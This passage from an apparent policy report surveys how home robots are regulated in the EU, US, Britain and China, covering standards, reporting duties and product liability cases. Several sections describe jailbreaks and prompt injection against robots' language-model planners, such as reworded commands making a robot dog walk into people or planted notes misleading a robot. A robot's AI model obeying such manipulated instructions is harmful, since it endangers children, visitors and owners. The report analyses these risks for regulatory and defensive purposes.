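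On 7 July 2014, the distributor sent the German manufacturer three videos of the problem, one showing a lid moving towards the open position during use. The distributor sold another 9,443 machines over the next two months and did not warn the public until 23 September, when it posted a notice on Facebook. It then sent new sealing rings to more than 104,000 customers. In March 2016, when it knew of 35 serious injuries, it said in a statement that the machine was absolutely safe and that there had never been a recall.

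Australian law requires a supplier to report a serious injury within two days of learning about it. The distributor reported 14 injuries late, one of them by more than three years. Only A$108,500 of the court's A$4,608,500 penalty was for the late reports, according to *When a mandatory report is required*, guidance from the ACCC, the consumer regulator. The distributor had made A$3.74 million after tax from the machines it sold while hiding the problem, so the penalty for late reporting alone would not have deterred a company that considered only money.

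The Australian reporting duty has a clear advantage over the American one because it doesn't depend on finding a defect. A supplier must report any death or serious injury that its product caused or may have caused. An American company first has to judge whether what it knows points to a defect or an unreasonable risk, which gives it a reason to keep investigating instead of reporting. That judgement would be especially difficult to make about a robot. If a robot hands a child a knife once and then behaves perfectly in a thousand repeat tests, its maker may never identify a defect, but in Australia it would still have to report any serious injury that resulted.

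### What made some requirements effective

The most successful requirements specified what the machine had to achieve and left the method to the maker. Anyone with the right equipment could check the result without reading the maker's design documents, though none of the tests covered everything.

| Machine | What the tester does | Result required | A danger the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage door | Puts a two-inch block in the door's path | The door reverses within two seconds of touching it | A child's body gives way more than the block |
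| Walk-behind mower | Lets go of the handle control | The blade stops within three seconds | The operator pulls the mower back over a foot |
| Table saw (proposed) | Moves a probe into the blade at one metre a second | The cut is no deeper than 3.5 mm | A hand slips into the blade faster than that |
| Hoverboard | Overcharges, short-circuits and drops it | No fire or explosion | The rider falls off |

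Parts of a robot could have tests like these. For example, a laboratory could release a robot's stop button while the robot carries a full jug of water, and measure how much lands on the floor. No such test exists for whether a robot avoids doing anything dangerous in a kitchen.

Good requirements also allowed for predictable misuse. Warnings had not stopped children from racing under closing garage doors, but the electric eye protected the children who ignored them. The mower control protected operators who forgot that the blade was still turning. A table-saw guard, by contrast, helps only if the owner leaves it in place. A robot maker that tells owners to keep children away, but doesn't design the robot to respond safely when a child climbs on it, is relying on a warning, which is the weakest kind of protection.

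Regulators used injury data to learn which misuse to expect and whether a remedy had worked. The commission gets much of this data from a sample of hospital emergency departments, whose records identify the product involved. Those records may work badly for robots. If a robot pours boiling water on somebody's arm, a nurse might record a scald from a kettle, and the commission wouldn't connect the injury with the robot. Even a correct record wouldn't show whether the planner made a mistake, a remote operator was in control or a visitor had told the robot to do it. Only the robot's log could show that, and the company would normally hold it.

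Outsiders can fill some of the gap. Over six weeks in 2016, 87 Thermomix owners reported problems through a form set up by a consumer group, according to CHOICE's *Thermomix to pay $4.6m for downplaying burn risks*. But companies can keep customers quiet. Thermomix's distributor offered one customer a refund only if she agreed not to disclose the terms or criticise the company. The judge said such clauses often hide wrongdoing from the public.

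### Where robots break the pattern

Apart from wear, a garage door opener made in 1994 still works much as it did then, whereas a home robot may behave differently after an overnight software update with no change to its hardware. American safety rules apply according to the date of manufacture, and the law lists the model number and the dates of manufacture and sale among the contents of a recall notice, but not the software version. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may add other information, so it could ask for the version without a change in the law. But it would still have to determine which versions were dangerous, and two robots from the same production line could be running different ones.

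Updates also make some recalls easier. The Thermomix distributor needed months to send out its sealing rings, whereas a robot company could disable a dangerous skill on every connected robot in a day. Unlike a new sealing ring, however, a software correction may affect unrelated functions. Retraining a planner to be more careful with kettles, for example, might change how it handles medicines.

Open-ended functions make it hard to recall only some of a robot's abilities. SharkNinja could tell owners to stop pressure-cooking because that function had its own lid, but a robot makes tea with the same hands, camera and planner it uses to water a plant. If the maker blocked requests for tea, an owner could still ask the robot to fill a cup from the kettle, so the maker might have to withdraw everything that involves hot liquid.

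The cases also involve carelessness, bad luck and poor design, but no one deliberately using the machine to hurt someone. A test with a wooden block can miss a position in which the door fails to reverse. An attacker would search for such weak points and could share what works. Ordinary defects tend to injure a few people at a time, which gives regulators some warning, but a jailbreak or security flaw could affect thousands of robots on the same day, after years without an injury report.

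American law requires a company to tell the commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. When researchers show a company that its robot will walk into people after a simple change of wording, as they did with the Go2 robot dog, there is a good argument that the company must report it within 24 hours. No court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak counts as a defect for this purpose, and a company could argue that every language model has the same weakness.

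## What must a home robot satisfy before and after it is sold?

A company can usually sell a home robot in the United States or the European Union after doing its own checks, without outside testing. No country appears to require testing whether someone can persuade or trick the robot's language model into causing harm. The EU comes closest, with machinery rules that apply from 20 January 2027 and require makers to consider malicious interference.

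Laws of this kind tend to be general, and technical standards fill in the detail. Standards are normally voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow the EU's "harmonised" standards, because a product that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

### ISO 13482, the closest standard to a home robot

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. A robot that makes tea and folds laundry is a mobile servant robot. The standard applies to users of any age or ability and deals with hazards in normal use and in conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. ISO acknowledged in the standard that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from collisions.

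The standard excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed running speed is 6.2 metres a second, or about 22 km/h, so at full speed it would fall outside the standard that fits it best. 1X could solve this by capping the speed, since few households need a robot to move that fast.

ISO 13482 has been under revision for years. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final text for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already advertises a webinar on a 2026 edition. This suggests the industry expects the new edition soon, but doesn't prove that ISO has published it.

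The 2024 draft no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. It applies to a robot with several uses if any of those uses is within its scope, so it would cover a servant robot that also vacuums. According to a footnote, makers should check whether the measurements in some older standards suit children and elderly people.

Three parts of the draft are relevant to language models: those on autonomous decisions, protection against unauthorised use, and cybersecurity. Together they could cover a robot that misjudges a hot pan and a stranger who logs in with a stolen password. They fit jailbreaks and prompt injection less well, because the person attempting a jailbreak is often authorised to give orders, and a robot can read an injected prompt from a note on a table without anyone logging in. The draft's table of contents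 has no clause on either. It lists example methods for evaluating braking distance and boarding a lift, but none for resistance to manipulation, so a maker that wanted to test this would probably have to choose its own attacks and pass mark.

### Jae-Seong Lee's objection

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revision in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety isn't a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what people do, and people change what the robot perceives and does next. Lee says the standard and its related guidance acknowledge hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but set no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from this interaction.

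One possible solution is to limit where the robot may work and who may be near it. Lee replies that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't a home robot, since children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. Lee also objects that older people are not systematically included in the groups writing the standard, although many care robots are meant for them. Those groups have to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable.

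ISO cannot enforce its standards and governments would have to do so, so Lee expects too much of a standard in complaining that the revision lacks enforcement mechanisms. The complaint about test methods is much stronger, and the jailbreak experiments support it. In those experiments, the same robot with the same software became far more dangerous when the speaker changed the wording. A test that measures only force and speed would give the same result before and after that change.

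Lee wants engineers to ask whether a robot stays safe across every human condition it will encounter. That is the right question for a home, but it can't yet serve as a test because nobody can list all those conditions. ISO's committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

### A household standard for appliances that become robots

The International Electrotechnical Commission is preparing a separate standard, IEC 63682, as part of its IEC 60335 series on appliances. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, explains that companies are giving increasing autonomy to products that people used to operate by hand. The German project began in January 2024, according to DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). BSI released the British version for comment in January 2026, and VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) gives 15 July 2026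 as the deadline for objections to the German one. The standard was therefore still a draft in summer 2026, with at least one more vote likely before publication.

The draft covers mains- and battery-powered robots for indoor use and the reasonably foreseeable hazards they present to "all persons", which should include visitors as well as owners. That would improve on Part 1 of the series, which generally leaves out children playing with an appliance.

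The original proposal excluded robots covered by ISO 13482. It also left the dangers of each function to the appliance standards, such as the one for kettles. If the finished standard keeps this division, a humanoid that makes tea would be covered mainly by ISO 13482, and the kettle standard would still be written for a person pouring. Neither the proposal nor the published summary of the 2026 draft mentions spoken instructions or attempts to mislead a model.

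The commission has already published one standard on household robots, but it covers performance and excludes safety. The European edition of IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2026) applies to wheeled robots no taller than 1.75 metres and no faster than 1.5 metres a second. A buyer who saw the standard's number on a box could easily think the maker had tested the robot for safety.

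### A balancing standard that stops at the factory gate

Two-legged robots particularly need a standard because cutting the power can make them fall. ISO is writing one for robots that need active control to stay upright, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), but it applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. ISO 25785-1 also excludes robots whose movement is entirely under an operator's control, and NEO has done some of its work that way.

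ISO 25785-1 has reached the committee-draft stage. The component maker Novanta says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. In *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, the trade publication Robot Today expected it in 2026 or 2027, but Novanta is better placed to know because it belongs to the working group.

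In the meantime, factories can use safety equipment outside the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a supervision system that uses certified external components in a partly enclosed workspace, though the robot's own response to a stop signal remained uncertified. A family is unlikely to install industrial sensors in its kitchen, so a home robot needs more of its protection built in. The ISO 13482 draft has clauses on stability while carrying loads, stability in a collision, and loss of power, all of which matter for a humanoid. However, Robot Today points out that ISO did not design ISO 13482 for robots that walk on two legs or use AI to make decisions.

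ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, to set requirements common to industrial and service robots. Comments on the second working draft have closed. The draft excludes service robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so it would do little for a robot like NEO. The latest edition of ISO 10218, the best-known robot standard, also excludes household products (ISO, 2025).

### UL 3300, which companies can use now

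UL 3300 is the only one of the newer safety standards that is finished. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), as the standard is titled, covers the robotic functions of these products in the United States and Canada. It supplements the standards for a product's other functions, so a robot that heats food would also need to meet the requirements for heating food.

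The standard does not cover robots intended to move people or steady them on their feet, even at home. A robot that brings an elderly man tea could therefore qualify for certification, but it would fall outside the standard's scope if its maker also sold it to help him out of his chair. General-purpose robots are likely to do both tasks.

UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that a robot must cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse. After two years of published jailbreaks, an owner's attempts to get around a robot's refusal are surely foreseeable, so a certifier could reasonably ask about them. But the standard's published scope mentions neither language models nor manipulated instructions, and a certifier that tested only the robot's movement and grip would not discover whether a child could persuade it to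 put a fork in the microwave and turn it on.

| Standard | Status in 2026 | Would it cover a robot like NEO? | Does it address a manipulated model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published | Yes, at up to 20 km/h | Only as a possible cause of wrong decisions |
| ISO 13482 revision | Final draft, unpublished in June | Yes, at up to 20 km/h | Clauses on autonomous decisions and cybersecurity, but no listed clause on jailbreaks or planted text |
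| IEC 63682 | Draft | Doubtful if it excludes ISO 13482 robots | No mention in its published summary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | No, industrial use only | No mention in its published scope |
| ISO 25874 | Working draft | No, if ISO 13482 covers the robot | No mention in its published scope |
| UL 3300 | Published | Yes, unless its maker sells it to move or steady people | Perhaps, as foreseeable misuse |

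### When a European maker may approve its own robot

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of a robotics committee at NSAI, Ireland's standards body. Makers will normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They assess the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. For a short list of products they must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. The list includes systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

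The Machinery Regulation might not apply to a home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as washing machines, if EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them, and a robot that does household chores arguably resembles such an appliance. It would then have to meet those older rules, which require protection against non-electrical dangers "revealed by experience", but almost nobody has experience of living with a general-purpose robot. However, the ISO 13482 draft has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, so its committee evidently expected at least some service robots to count as machinery.

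If the robot is machinery, the need for an outside check depends on whether machine learning ensures a safety function. Suppose the planner decides how to make tea while a simple circuit limits the arm's force. The planner ensures no safety function, so the maker can approve the robot without an outside check. But if the robot relies on a trained camera model to stop when a toddler comes near, that model ensures a safety function, and the robot needs an outside check.

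The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear when such a model fits that description. The term could cover any system that has learned its behaviour from data, or only one that continues to learn after the sale. The law's history favours the narrower reading, because in 2021 the European Commission proposed an outside check for all AI systems that ensure safety functions, and the final text replaced that wording with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour.

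| Use of machine learning in the robot | Who assesses it under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| It plans chores, and fixed circuits provide the protection | The maker |
| It detects children and triggers a stop, but no longer learns | The maker on the narrow reading, a notified body on the broad one |
| It detects children and continues to learn in the home | A notified body, for that system only |

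A maker can therefore avoid the outside check by keeping machine learning out of its protective functions. This is good engineering for limits on force and speed, but it means no outsider has to examine the planner.

### What the European rules require of the robot

A maker that assesses its own robot must still meet the legal requirements. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. A visitor who leaves a misleading note for the robot fits that description well. An owner who jailbreaks the robot is not obviously a third party, so the maker would have to consider that case under foreseeable misuse, which the law ties to readily predictable human behaviour. It is certainly predictable that a child will reword a request the robot has refused. But a maker could argue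 that an adult who plans an assault with the robot is responsible for it, as they would be if they used a kitchen knife.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a "defined task and movement space". This limit suits a robot that moves pallets between two shelves, but it is hard to set for a general-purpose robot. Defining the task as "household chores" restricts almost nothing, and a robot limited to a list of 40 permitted chores is no longer general-purpose. NSAI notes that the risk assessment for these machines must consider how they will behave after the sale.

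The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, covers risks that more specific laws leave out. It requires makers to consider a product's effect on other products, its appeal to children, its cybersecurity and any ability to learn. A robot that can pour from any kettle in the house affects other products. Makers must carry out an internal risk analysis, but the Regulation does not require anyone else to check it before sale.

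The Cyber Resilience Act, a cybersecurity law that applies in full from 11 December 2027, will require makers to design connected products securely and fix weaknesses for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most products will need only the maker's own assessment. Stricter rules apply to certain categories, including general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. The maker of such an assistant may rely on its own assessment only if it fully follows recognised standards. Whether a robot belongs in that category depends on its core function, which is hard to identify in a humanoid that also controls household devices such as the television. Until the Act applies in full, makers must follow rules in force since August 2025 that require internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data.

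### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A tea-making robot's planner would therefore be exempt from these duties if the maker could approve the robot alone, however dangerous the planner's mistakes. Robot Today expects humanoids to count as high-risk through the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education. That list could plausibly cover a robot that marks exams, but not one that does laundry at home.

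The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The date for products had been August 2027.

The political agreement behind the amendment, which the EU's Parliament and Council reached in May 2026, also has makers of machinery follow the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. This spares companies two overlapping assessments. But the AI Act's requirements on training data, human oversight and resistance to attack are more specific to AI than anything now in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission may add AI requirements to the Regulation, and a home robot's safety depends on how fully the Commission carries over those in the AI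 Act.

The standards are late. NSAI reports that assessors reviewed 243 draft machinery standards and similar requests in the year to March 2025 and found that 198 did not comply with EU requirements. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the new edition of ISO 10218 gained harmonised status only on 7 September 2026, and under the old Directive, which then had about four months left.

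### Updates and accidents in Europe

An overnight update can change a planner's behaviour in every robot a company has sold. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" has to assess the machine again as if they were its maker. A modification is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to need certain new protective measures. A company that announces monthly updates in advance has planned them, so they are not substantial modifications. The rule is aimed at others who alter a machine, such as a workshop that fits a stronger arm.

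The company remains responsible for the robot's safety, and its original risk assessment should have covered foreseeable changes. But no outsider has to review a new planner before it reaches homes, unless the update also affects a system that originally needed assessment by a notified body.

The Regulation requires the machine to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload and, for self-evolving systems, data on safety-related decisions for a year. After an accident, an investigator could find out which version of the safety software was running. But if the maker has classified the planner as having no safety function, these duties don't clearly cover the planner's version or its reasoning, which the investigator would most want to see after a robot had put a sealed can on a burner.

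When a consumer product causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, the General Product Safety Regulation requires the maker to notify the authorities without undue delay. This duty also covers machinery sold to consumers and, as in Australia, applies even if the maker hasn't identified a defect. In a recall, the maker must normally offer the owner a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund.

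The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, well before the rest of the Act. A maker has 24 hours to give a first warning of a weakness that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to give a fuller account. The Act counts a weakness as actively exploited only if a malicious person has used it without the permission of the system's owner. An outsider's prompt injection could qualify, if regulators accept that a model's susceptibility to it is a weakness in the product. An abusive owner who jailbreaks the robot to frighten a partner would not trigger the duty, because the owner gave permission.

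### American law and a commission with one member

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for home robots, so a maker has nothing to certify to the Consumer Product Safety Commission before selling one. A robot like NEO needs federal approval for its radios, but that approval mainly covers interference and human exposure to radio waves. If a company sold the robot to treat an illness or compensate for a disability, the Food and Drug Administration could regulate it as a medical device.

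Two of the commission's staff attended a two-day meeting on UL 3300, where a task group decided which robots on a list the standard should cover (Dayal, 2021, *CPSC Staff Meeting Log*). Because the commission generally has to rely on a voluntary standard that works, UL 3300 could become the main American benchmark for home robots without any new rule, as UL 2272 did for hoverboards.

So far, official recognition of UL 3300 concerns workplaces. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognised the testing company UL LLC to certify robots to the standard from 31 December 2025. This helps an employer who wants a certified robot in a hotel lobby, but companies don't have to obtain the same certificate for robots they sell to families.

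The commission is also in a weak position to write a rule. President Trump dismissed three of its five commissioners in May 2025, and in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the three challenged them. A fourth commissioner left in August, so Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, entered 2026 as the only member. The statute requires a quorum of three, or two when enough seats are vacant. A robot maker could therefore challenge a new rule in court by arguing that one person had no power to issue it. The administration has also proposed moving the commission's work into the health department, which would require an act of Congress.

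No federal or state law on the safety of general-purpose home robots appears to have passed, though some state laws cover parts of the problem. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. For many products, this means a password that is unique to each device or that the owner must set before first use. This requirement addresses the kind of break-in that affected the robot vacuums, but not jailbreaks. A Massachusetts bill, first introduced in 2023, would ban robots with weapons attached and the use of robots to threaten or harass people. The second ban would punish an abusive owner but would not require the maker to design the robot differently.

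American companies also face fewer duties when they update a robot. No general rule requires a maker to tell the commission about a new planner or to test the robot again. The duty to report dangerous defects still applies to the updated robot.

### Britain's powers to write new rules

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act became law in July 2025. It lets ministers make product rules, including rules about software that forms part of a product, and choose whether to follow EU requirements. The Act itself sets no requirements for home robots, so its effect on them will depend on the regulations ministers write under it.

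British law already requires consumer products to be safe and lets makers approve most machines themselves. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have also had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates. The contact requirement might have helped Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, the researchers whose messages Unitree stopped answering in 2025. Northern Ireland, unlike Great Britain, still applies many EU product rules.

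### China's standards for humanoids

China is the only one of these jurisdictions to treat humanoid robots as a separate category. In February 2026 its industry ministry announced a six-part standards system for them. According to Robot Today, the parts cover terminology, AI models, components, whole machines, safety and ethics, and specific uses such as household service. The system grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, and a robot keeps its grade wherever it works.

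A buyer can learn little about safety from such a grade, because a more capable robot can also be better at carrying out a harmful instruction, as Huang and colleagues' jailbreak tests suggested. The industry ministry has since proposed creating at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on test methods and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

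On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that eight of them cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, personal data and data recording. The ninth, on ethics, is aimed at humanoids that work closely with people, including in home care and childcare. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots, get the user's agreement before intimate contact and have a one-touch control for their emotional mode. They could not encourage emotional dependence. Each would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible.

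The ethics proposal deals mainly with robots that manipulate people, rather than with people who jailbreak robots. Unitree is one of the companies helping to draft it. Of the nine standards, the one on data recording could do the most for physical safety if it requires robots to keep the instructions they receive and the plans they make. The public has only a week to comment, from 3 to 9 December.

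Two days earlier, the science ministry had issued ethical guidelines for robot research. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the guidelines call for ways for a person to intervene, take control, and suspend or end the robot's operation. Under the guidelines, developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should also prevent over-reliance and improper inducement. As Xinhua describes them, the guidelines set out principles but no test.

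### One robot under four sets of rules

The table uses the example of a two-legged robot with two arms and a Wi-Fi connection. Its maker updates its language-model planner every month, and fixed circuits limit its force. The table assumes that the EU treats the robot as machinery and shows the requirements as of January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

| Place | Before sale | After an update to the planner | After a serious injury |
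|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The maker assesses the whole robot. A notified body assesses only self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions, and this robot has none. | The maker checks its own update. The robot logs versions of its safety software. | The maker notifies the authorities without undue delay. They can investigate and order a recall. |
| United States | The maker decides what to test, apart from the approval for its radios. A laboratory may certify the robot to UL 3300 if the maker asks. | The maker checks its own update, with no general duty to report it. | The maker judges whether it must report a defect or an unreasonable risk. The commission can negotiate or order a recall. |
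| Great Britain | The maker assesses the robot and states how long security updates will last. | The maker checks its own update. | The maker notifies the authorities if it learns that the robot is unsafe. They can order a recall. |
| China | General product rules apply. The nine mandatory humanoid standards are still proposals. | The maker checks its own update. The proposed standards may add duties on data recording. | Market regulators can investigate and order a recall. The proposed identifier would help them trace who was responsible. |

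## Who is liable when a home robot injures someone?

If a home robot injures someone because of a fault in its design or software, its maker will usually have to pay, in both the United States and the European Union. Cases are harder when someone else contributed to the injury, such as an owner who jailbroke the robot or a stranger who left a misleading note. An American jury may divide the damages between the maker and that person, whereas new EU rules let the injured person recover full damages from the maker if the robot was defective. No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a language-model-driven home robot, so the best guides are cases about cars, chatbots and ordinary household products.

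### What an injured person must prove in America

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Its modern form dates from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a household machine that combined a saw, drill and lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. California's Supreme Court held the maker strictly liable, meaning that Greenman had to prove the machine was defective but not that the maker had been careless. Courts later extended this protection to bystanders, so a visitor can sue the maker of a robot that someone else bought.

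The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many state courts follow, describes three kinds of defect. One is a manufacturing defect, in which a product "departs from its intended design", as a robot would if a worker fitted its force sensor badly. A planner's mistake rarely fits this definition, because every robot of that model runs the same software.

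A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced such a risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The institute adds that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

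Most arguments about robots will concern design. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person proposes an alternative, and the claim succeeds, roughly, if

$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the alternative, including any loss of usefulness, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of injury with the actual and alternative designs, and $L$ is the size of the harm. The guardrail experiments could provide evidence for such a claim. A visitor who argued that the maker should have installed RoboSafe would probably lose, because that guardrail blocked most safe requests in the October comparison. Llama Guard is a more promising alternative because, when checking requests, it more than halved the harm rate and blocked few safe ones.

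The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Florida's courts use both tests, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business lobby filed in a case against Tesla. California's Supreme Court, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), limited the consumer-expectations test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know how safely a robot should carry a kettle across a kitchen, but not how well a two-legged machine should balance, so the test is better suited to scalding injuries than to injuries caused by a robot falling. Advertising also affects what consumers expect, and an injured person's lawyer would show the jury that 1X's leaders called NEO the safest humanoid on earth.

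### Misuse and other people's acts

A maker can be liable for injuries caused by misuse it should have foreseen. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend standing nearby. Maryland's highest court held that the maker could be liable for giving no warning. It was enough that the maker should have foreseen someone bringing cologne near a flame, even if it couldn't have foreseen that exact use.

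In *Lugo v. LJN Toys* (1990), a child threw part of a toy robot and injured another child. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the toy's maker should have foreseen this. Given the published jailbreaks, a jury would probably find it foreseeable that a child would try to trick a robot.

Altering a product is different from misusing it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of its plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer had known about the hole. A robot company would argue that an owner who jailbreaks a planner has likewise removed a safety device.

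The visitor can reasonably reply that a jailbreak does not alter the robot. The person jailbreaking it talks to it, as the maker intended, and the protection fails. The New York court also softened its position in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. It held that a maker may have to warn people about the danger of such alterations.

An outsider's act can break the chain of causation between a defect and an injury, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court held that fertiliser makers weren't responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which terrorists had turned fertiliser into explosives. But the American Law Institute's earlier *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) states that a crime doesn't break the chain if the likelihood of that crime is what made the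 defendant negligent. For example, a security firm that leaves a door unlocked can still be liable for a burglary. An injured visitor would argue that planted text is a similar case, since a defence against prompt injection is meant to stop strangers who try it.

### Whether software counts as a product

A robot is clearly a product, so a visitor can sue its maker without settling whether the software inside is also a product. That question matters more in a claim against the company that supplied the language model. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms.

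*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further towards treating AI as a product. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged maker of a component.

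The distinction would usually favour someone injured by a robot, because a command to tilt a kettle is part of how a machine works and hardly an idea. But the decision came from one trial judge early in the case, and no jury or appeals court tested it because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle.

### A distracted driver and a car maker

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best available guide to how a jury might divide blame between a careless user and the maker of a partly automated machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

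The jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about

$$0.33 \times 129 \approx 43 \text{ million dollars}$$

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the full $129 million, which would not reduce the award.

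The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. A home robot could have similar safeguards, such as a list of forbidden tasks, a check that an adult is supervising, and an automatic stop when someone reaches under the spout.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the safety features. It argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering some safety technology but not more, and so discourages companies from offering any. But the trial judge wrote in February 2026 that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

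Tesla has appealed the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to throw it out. In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending, and no decision appears to have followed. If the verdict stands, robot makers will find it harder to argue that a user's recklessness clears them of liability, or that a safeguard was unnecessary because no competitor had it.

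Florida courts must judge a design by what engineers knew when the company made the product. This rule fits robots badly because a robot built in 2026 might be running a planner from 2028, and it isn't obvious which year's knowledge should count.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and robots sold earlier stay under the old rules. The original wording mistakenly set the start date a day later, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

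Makers must pay for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data caused by defects in their products, however careful they were. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A breach of privacy alone does not entitle someone to compensation under these rules, so a guest whom a robot had secretly filmed would need to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

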